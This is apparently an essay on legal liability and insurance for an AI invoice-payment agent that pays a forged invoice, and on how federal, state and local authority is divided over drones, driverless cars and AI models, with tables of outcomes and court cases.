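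At this point the workshop bears the whole loss. Its bank will probably refuse a refund, because the payment came from software that the workshop had authorised. The workshop might owe the dealer less if the dealer's carelessness had let the fraudster into its email. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer had sent the money for 20 vehicles to a hacker, and a US appeals court called for a trial on whether either dealer's carelessness had contributed to the fraud. The example here assumes that the workshop's dealer did nothing wrong.

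The workshop claims that the accounting-software firm was negligent because it didn't test the agent on forged invoices. The firm replies that the loss is purely financial and that its contract with the workshop governs it. The contract limits the firm's liability to a year's fees, or $1,200. If the court agrees with the firm, the workshop bears the remaining $38,800.

If the court allows the negligence claim, it has to divide the blame. Suppose it assigns 50% to the firm for poor testing, 20% to the AI company for a known weakness in its model, and 30% to the workshop for letting emails change bank details. The firm then owes $20,000 and the AI company $8,000, and the workshop bears $12,000. But the workshop has to prove each company's failure, and an expert who can replay the payment might cost more than the workshop recovers. If the firm is bankrupt and each company owes only its own share,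 as in the Tesla case, the workshop bears $32,000.

**Product liability.** The workshop has good evidence of a defect because a safer design was available, in which the payment tool held any payment to a new account until someone had phoned the supplier. But US courts disagree about when software is a product, and most would not award damages for a purely financial loss. The EU directive also excludes the claim. The workshop bears the full $40,000 loss unless it claims the $1,200 available under the contract.

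If a law modelled on the 2018 Act required insurance for payment agents and covered financial loss, the insurer would deduct 30% for the workshop's share of the blame and pay the workshop $28,000, perhaps within weeks. It would then claim from the two companies. Under the British rule, the insurer can recover only from someone who was liable to the victim. If the contract still limited the firm's liability to $1,200 and the AI company owed nothing, the insurer would lose $26,800.

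| Rule | Workshop | Accounting-software firm | AI company | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, claim limited by the contract | $38,800 | $1,200 | $0 | – |
| Negligence, court divides the blame | $12,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 | – |
| Product liability alone | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | – |
| Insurer pays first, existing limits remain | $12,000 | $1,200 | $0 | $26,800 |
| Insurer pays first, developers liable for financial loss | $12,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

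The workshop is equally well off in the last two rows, but the developers pay for their mistakes only in the last one. A law that copied only the insurance rule would compensate customers without doing much to make agents safer. In the last row, the insurer would also bear the risk that a developer was bankrupt or that its fault was impossible to prove.

### Could agents be insured?

No general law requires insurance for AI agents. Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. A company may also already have fraud insurance, but that policy might not pay if the fraudster deceived software instead of an employee.

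Britain's pay-first rule for some payment fraud shows that such rules can cover purely financial loss. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund many people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The rule covers consumers, charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff. It was designed for people who had been deceived, and may not fit a payment that an agent decided to make.

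An insurer would need to estimate how often agents fail, which it could do for invoice agents because invoices can be counted. The accounting-software firm's agent handles 2.4 million invoices a year for its thousand customers. Suppose it pays one $40,000 forgery in every 400,000 invoices. The six losses a year would total $240,000, or $240 per workshop before the insurer's own costs. The insurer could charge less to workshops that hold payments to new accounts, which would give them a reason to use safer settings even if no regulator required it.

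An insurer's losses from car crashes are fairly steady from year to year because most crashes happen independently, but agents can fail together. If one faulty update led 50 of the firm's customers to each pay a $40,000 forgery on the same morning, the loss would be $2 million, more than eight years of expected claims. To limit this risk, the insurer could cap what each agent may pay in a day and require the firm to release updates to a few customers first.

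Compulsory insurance would be much harder to apply to general-purpose agents, because an insurer cannot easily set a price for covering any task a user thinks of. It could start with agents that make payments, for which the number of transactions and the largest possible loss are known. Even then, insurers might refuse to cover a small developer until it had a track record, which it could not build without customers. Lawmakers could let such a firm start with a low payment limit, so that an insurer would risk little while the firm built its record.

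## National, state and local authority

Rules for agents could come from Congress, a state legislature or a city council. When those rules clash, the US Constitution makes federal law prevail over state and local law. Lawyers call this preemption, and it takes three forms:

- **Express preemption** comes from the words of a federal statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws that relate to an air carrier's prices, routes or services, so a state could not cap what an interstate drone carrier charges for a delivery.
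- **Field preemption** applies when federal regulation covers a subject so thoroughly that Congress must have meant to leave states no room. A state could not create its own licence for drone pilots, even by copying the FAA's.
- **Conflict preemption** applies when nobody can obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. If the FAA lets a company fly beyond its pilot's sight, a city that forbids all such flights is in the way.

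### Newton's drone ordinance

In December 2016 the city council of Newton, Massachusetts, approved rules for drones under 55 pounds, mainly to protect residents' privacy. Offenders would get one warning and then a $50 fine. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone pilot certificate, challenged four of the rules in court. Judge William Young struck down all four in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017).

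| Newton's rule | Why it fell |
|---|---|
| Owners must register every drone with the city clerk | The FAA had declared federal registration exclusive unless it approved another scheme, and Newton had not asked |
| No flight below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission | The FAA generally keeps small drones below 400 feet, so together with the next rule this left nowhere to fly without permission |
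| No flight over city land without the city's permission | It had no height limit, so it also reached into airspace that federal law opens to aircraft |
| No flight beyond the operator's line of sight | The FAA lets a second person watch the drone for the pilot, and can waive the requirement |

Newton said its register filled a gap, because a federal appeals court had ruled earlier that year that the FAA could not make owners register model aircraft. Young answered that the ordinance covered every drone, not only models.

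But Young rejected Singer's broadest claim, that all drone regulation is exclusively federal. When the FAA issued its drone rules in 2016, it wrote that land use, zoning, privacy, trespass and policing are generally not subject to federal regulation. Earlier rulings do treat air safety as exclusively federal, and Young relied on them when he struck down the line-of-sight rule.

Newton's bans on spying with a drone and on interfering with crewed aircraft survived because Singer had not challenged them, so the court did not decide whether they were valid. Young left the city free to redraft the rest. According to Rupprecht Law, Newton appealed and then dropped the appeal, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

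### What the FAA leaves to states and cities

In its *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023), the FAA claims "exclusive jurisdiction over certain regulatory fields, not over certain airspace". Those fields are aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace, and the claim applies at every height, down to the ground. In the agency's view, a state may still pass a law that affects low flights if the law has another purpose and leaves drones reasonable use of the air.

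A city that banned drones everywhere to protect privacy would very likely lose in court, but a privacy rule for low flights over parks or schools would have a better chance. Cities may also choose where drones take off and land. The FAA now considers local registration probably acceptable if it is simple record-keeping, so a narrower version of Newton's register might survive today.

This guidance is not a formal rule, and courts may read it differently. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Texas, relied on the guidance when it upheld the state's drone law in October 2023. The court later withdrew that opinion and replaced it with Judge Don Willett's opinion in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024), which reached the same result on preemption.

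The Texas law makes it a crime to photograph people or private property from a drone for surveillance. It also bans flights below 400 feet over prisons, large sports venues and critical infrastructure such as refineries. A journalist and two press associations argued that the photography limits violated freedom of speech and that federal law displaced the flight limits. They lost on both points, although the court did not rule out challenges to particular prosecutions.

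On preemption, Willett overstated the FAA's guidance when he wrote that it "expressly permitted" the flight limits. The guidance says that restrictions over some infrastructure are more likely to be valid if they apply only at lower heights and still let drones pass above. Texas bans flights up to 400 feet, which is generally as high as a small drone may go, so drones have hardly any room to pass above the restricted area. Newton's rule failed for the same reason. *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments*, a commentary by the law firm Wiley, calls the court's misreading of the guidance "especially problematic".

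The result is easier to defend than the reasoning. Texas closed particular sites to drones, whereas Newton had closed a whole city. At most of those sites, Texas also exempts commercial operators who follow FAA rules.

### Delivery drones in College Station

Noise is harder to assign to one level of government, because local residents hear it but the FAA regulates aircraft noise at its source. In College Station, Texas, Amazon flew up to 200 drone deliveries a day from a depot near homes. It asked the FAA to let it fly about 470 a day, every day of the year, with a new drone model. That would raise the annual total from 52,000 to about 171,000.

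Mayor John Nichols (2024) wrote to the FAA on behalf of the city council that July. The city welcomed the new drone, which it understood to be 40% quieter, but asked the agency to delay the extra flights and longer hours until Amazon did more about noise. He added that so many flights might not fit the site's zoning, which allowed limited commercial uses compatible with nearby neighbourhoods.

The FAA approved the expansion two months later. Its *Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024) estimated that noise at the edge of any residential property would average no more than 55 decibels, below the agency's threshold of 65 for a significant impact. Fortune (2024) reported that the city manager's informal readings had ranged from 47 to 61 decibels, and 60 is about as loud as an office.

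These figures don't refute the residents. The FAA's measure averages sound energy over a day and gives extra weight to noise at night. If every flight is equally loud and the share at night stays the same, going from N₁ to N₂ flights raises the average by

10 × log₁₀(N₂/N₁) decibels

Going from 200 flights to 470 adds only 3.7 decibels to the average noise level, although residents would hear more than twice as many drones. Quieter drones could cancel that increase, but they would interrupt residents just as often.

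College Station had little power to set a stricter limit. Texas law bars cities from regulating drones, according to UAS Vision's *Noise Complaints Ground Amazon's Delivery Drones in Texas*. Magill (2025) reported in *Amazon Shifts Drone Delivery Strategy to New U.S. Cities* that Amazon ended the service on 31 August 2025, saying its lease was about to expire and it was moving on to other places. Nobody found out whether zoning could have limited the number of flights.

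Other cities have since focused on regulating where drones launch and land. In September 2026 the council of Belvedere, California, voted 3–2 to advance an ordinance that keeps delivery hubs out of homes and limits where drones can land, according to Callister's *Belvedere approves Marin's first commercial drone delivery rules* (2026). OPB's *Portland considers moratorium on delivery drones* (2026) reported a first step towards restrictions in Portland, Oregon, that October. On 7 December, Kaye's *For Drone Deliveries in Flight* (2026) reported that Portland's council would soon vote on an emergency moratorium, and that towns in Massachusetts and South Carolina had also moved to restrict or ban launch pads.

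Wheat Ridge, Colorado, is taking a bigger legal risk. Its council has discussed banning drones over most public spaces, and such a ban may exceed the city's authority, according to TechSpot's *Drones could be banned over most public spaces in this Colorado city* (2026).

Local control of launch sites also has limits. Amazon's newer drone can deliver up to 7.5 miles from its depot, so a small town that refuses a depot may still have drones flying over it from a depot in a neighboring town. If a city refused every site, a company licensed as an interstate air carrier could argue that the Airline Deregulation Act preempts the ban because it significantly affects the company's services.

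### Stopping a dangerous drone

Until recently, only four federal departments could legally disable a drone in flight. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, extends that power to state and local police and prison agencies. According to *U.S. Drone Rules Go Hardline* (Wieczorek, 2026), officers need federal training and certification, may use only approved equipment, and may disrupt or destroy a drone only when it poses a credible threat. They must report each time they do so.

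Congress shared enforcement with police forces while keeping control of the rules. The Act lets a police force stop a dangerous drone over a stadium, but it doesn't let the city decide which drones may fly there.

The drone disputes suggest a working division in which the federal government controls flight and local governments control land use, privacy and nuisance. Local control of nuisance is the least secure of the three, since College Station could measure drone noise but not limit it. A state can also take from its cities any power the federal government leaves them, as Texas did.

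### Two views of the patchwork for cars

In 2017, Congress tried to settle how the federal government and the states would divide authority over driverless cars. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, but the Senate never voted on its own bill, the AV START Act. Both bills would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, but would have let them keep their traffic laws.

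Safety groups warned that the bills would undermine state and local responsibility for road safety, and unions, trial lawyers and insurers also opposed them. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, in their 2026 Washington Examiner article *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, dismiss these objections as "rubbish" because the bills dealt only with the vehicle. But a driverless vehicle does the driving itself, so a ban on regulating its performance can extend to traffic law.

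A new SELF DRIVE Act reached the House in 2026. It would give NHTSA authority over the design and safety standards of driving systems, override state laws on those subjects, require manufacturers to submit safety cases, and widen exemptions for cars without traditional controls. In his interview with The Regulatory Review, Mark Fagan supports a single federal safety framework but would let states regulate how the cars operate on the streets, partly so that states can try different approaches. Jenkins reported that in August states were still writing rules for driverless trucks in the absence of federal rules.

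Critics of this patchwork argue that it delays a technology that could save lives. A company driving trucks from Texas to California has to meet every state's rules along the route, and its engineers may have to prove several times that the same brakes and software work. Frazier and Thierer count only 10 US cities that had authorised driverless cars by April 2026, and contrast this with China, where national policy leaves room for local experiments.

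Differing state rules do burden companies, but it is hard to say how much of the delay they caused. Fagan attributes the slow spread of robotaxis to the work of mapping each area and to people's unease about riding in them. Some states also required very little. Arizona let companies run cars with nobody inside on the basis of a written statement, so the differences between states gave companies a place to start while stricter states hesitated.

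Defenders of state authority can point to problems that states acted on first. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the 2023 dragging crash. The state's deadlines for companies to answer emergency crews took effect on 1 July 2026, a week before the head of NHTSA wrote to companies asking for solutions to the same problem. If Congress had barred states in 2017 from regulating the performance of driverless cars, companies might have challenged measures like these in court.

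Waymo's school bus violations support national authority. Its cars passed stopped buses in both Georgia and Texas, and a fault in their shared software must be repaired in every state. NHTSA can require that repair, while a state can restrict only the cars on its own roads.

It would make sense for Congress to displace state rules one subject at a time, as each federal standard takes effect. Vehicle law already works roughly this way. NHTSA has finished only one of its eleven rulemakings on automated vehicles, so a broad ban on state rules would leave many subjects with no rule. The drawback is that companies would have to comply with differing state rules until NHTSA replaced them.

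### San Francisco asks Congress for help

Driverless cars have been in San Francisco for years, but California decides whether they may operate, so the city can only comment. The DMV's 2026 rules left out testing data that the city's transport agencies had asked for.

In July 2026 San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, backed a bill in Congress by Representative Kevin Mullin to rein in automated vehicles, especially around first responders, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Waymo's cars had added to traffic jams on 4 July, after the trouble during the power cut the previous December. Lurie supported the bill although he had earlier promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city.

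San Francisco wanted a federal law because California had not given it enough, though people often assume that federal rules are weaker. A federal minimum for emergency response would also protect cities in states that require almost nothing. It would help San Francisco less if Congress also made that minimum a maximum, because California might then have to lower its requirements.

### A three-year limit on state AI laws

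Congress faces the same choice over AI. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with four colleagues. The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. State laws on how people use or deploy models would remain in force, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

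The sponsors released it as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. It has not displaced any state law, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| State law | Subject | Effect of the draft, according to Trahan's office |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of a model's training data | Preempted |
| California SB 942 | Marking AI-generated content, among other duties | Preempted in part |
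| Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Risks from the most powerful models | "Federalized", with state attorneys general able to enforce the federal standards |
| Laws on the use or deployment of AI | Many subjects | Not preempted |

The draft does not distinguish between preempting a law and federalizing it, but it would add federal requirements as well as displace the state safety laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also let states enforce federal standards, an approach similar to that of the SAFER SKIES Act.

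Brad Carson, who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill turns a floor into a ceiling, meaning that states could not demand more than the federal standard does. Brendan Steinhauser, the head of another safety group, said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. That is a useful test, and the draft may fail it on training data, because its sponsors say it would preempt California's disclosure law but do not list that law among those they would federalize.

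Frazier and Thierer would also bar states from regulating the training, evaluation and launch of leading models. They warn of more than 1,500 pending AI proposals across the country. That number overstates the burden, since many bills never pass and, as they concede, not all are regulatory. A better argument for national rules is that a developer releases one model nationally. If California required one safety test before release and New York a different one, the developer would have to pass both before anyone in Ohio could use the model.

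A three-year limit gives Congress a reason to return to the subject. But a state that found a new danger in 2028 might have to wait for Congress to act or for the limit to expire, while developers replaced their models several times.

### Dividing authority over something with no location

A drone depot has an address and a drone always has a position, but the joinery workshop's invoice agent has no useful equivalent of either. The model behind it may run in one data centre in the morning and another in the afternoon without the workshop noticing. A city could forbid a data centre on a particular street, but this wouldn't regulate which invoices the agent may pay.

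The FAA's approach still helps, because it depends mainly on what a law regulates and how much that law interferes with flight. For AI, the federal government could regulate the testing and release of models, and leave consumer protection, professional licensing and contracts to the states. States already license accountants and decide when a signature binds a company. They could hold an accountant responsible for a tax return that an AI agent drafted without needing a new theory of AI.

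Four invented state laws show how the division might work for the invoice agent.

| State law | How a company would comply | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers of payment agents must let customers cap payments | The accounting-software firm adds a setting | State |
| A licensed accountant must review any tax return an agent prepares | The workshop pays for a review | State |
| A model must pass the state's own forgery test before release | The AI company tests the model for that state | Federal government |
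| An agent may never give a customer incorrect legal information | Nobody can guarantee this, even with a new model | Disputed |

The last law regulates use, so the June draft might leave it in place. In practice, though, the law would press the AI company to retrain its model for everyone or withdraw it from the state. A city-wide ban on low drone flights raised the same problem, because its stated purpose was to protect privacy but it determined whether anyone could fly a drone in the city.

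A court could ask whether the business using or selling the agent can comply with a state law by changing the agent's permissions or instructions, or its own contracts. If so, the law should normally stand. If the business could comply only by using a different model, the law is in effect regulating development. This test would not settle every case, because the accounting-software firm might train the AI company's model further on its own invoices and so become a developer too. It also assumes that Congress sets real standards for models. If Congress barred state rules on development and wrote none of its own, the invoice agent would run on a model that no government had examined.

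### One payment, several states

Even a clear division between federal and state law would leave the states to sort out where their own authority overlaps. Suppose the workshop is in Oregon and pays a self-employed carver in Idaho. The accounting-software firm is in California, the bank is in South Dakota, and the model runs in Virginia. All five states might claim some authority over a single payment to the carver.

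A driverless truck follows one state's speed limit until the border and the other's after it, but the agent's payment has no point at which one state's rules stop applying and the other's begin. If Oregon required the firm to keep every payment record for five years, and Idaho let the carver demand deletion after one, the firm could not obey both. This is the strongest objection to leaving agents to state law, and the problem grows with scale, because the firm has a thousand customers whose suppliers could be anywhere.

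Online commerce already works under many states' laws. Every state has its own law on notifying people of data breaches. Since *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), states have been able to make online sellers collect sales tax even if the sellers have no premises in the state. Sellers use software that applies the right rate for the buyer's address. An AI agent could similarly check a supplier's address before paying.

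The *Wayfair* case also suggests a way to protect small firms. South Dakota applied its tax rule only to sellers with more than $100,000 in sales or at least 200 separate transactions in the state each year. A state could likewise exempt software firms with only a few in-state customers from its special rules for AI agents, while still applying its ordinary fraud laws to those firms.

Businesses can usually choose in a contract which state's law applies to disputes between them. The workshop and the accounting-software firm could choose Oregon's. That choice would not bind the carver, who never signed their contract, and it could not override a consumer protection law.

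The comparison with online shopping is imperfect because a seller usually knows what it is selling and where it will send the parcel, so it can work out which rules apply before the sale. A general-purpose agent may negotiate a price, disclose personal data and accept a contract within a few minutes, and each step may fall under a different law. The agent may not have the other party's location, and the user may not know that the agent has done anything legally important. A firm can manage this for payments by holding them until it has an address, but the problem is much harder for an agent that answers messages from strangers.

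States can reduce the overlap by adopting the same text. They did this for commercial transactions with the Uniform Commercial Code, whose rules on business payments by bank transfer apply in every state. Pennsylvania was the first to adopt the code, in 1953, but most other states took more than a decade to follow. If two states' laws on agents were impossible to obey together, as with the carver's records, Congress could resolve that one conflict and leave the rest of both laws in place.
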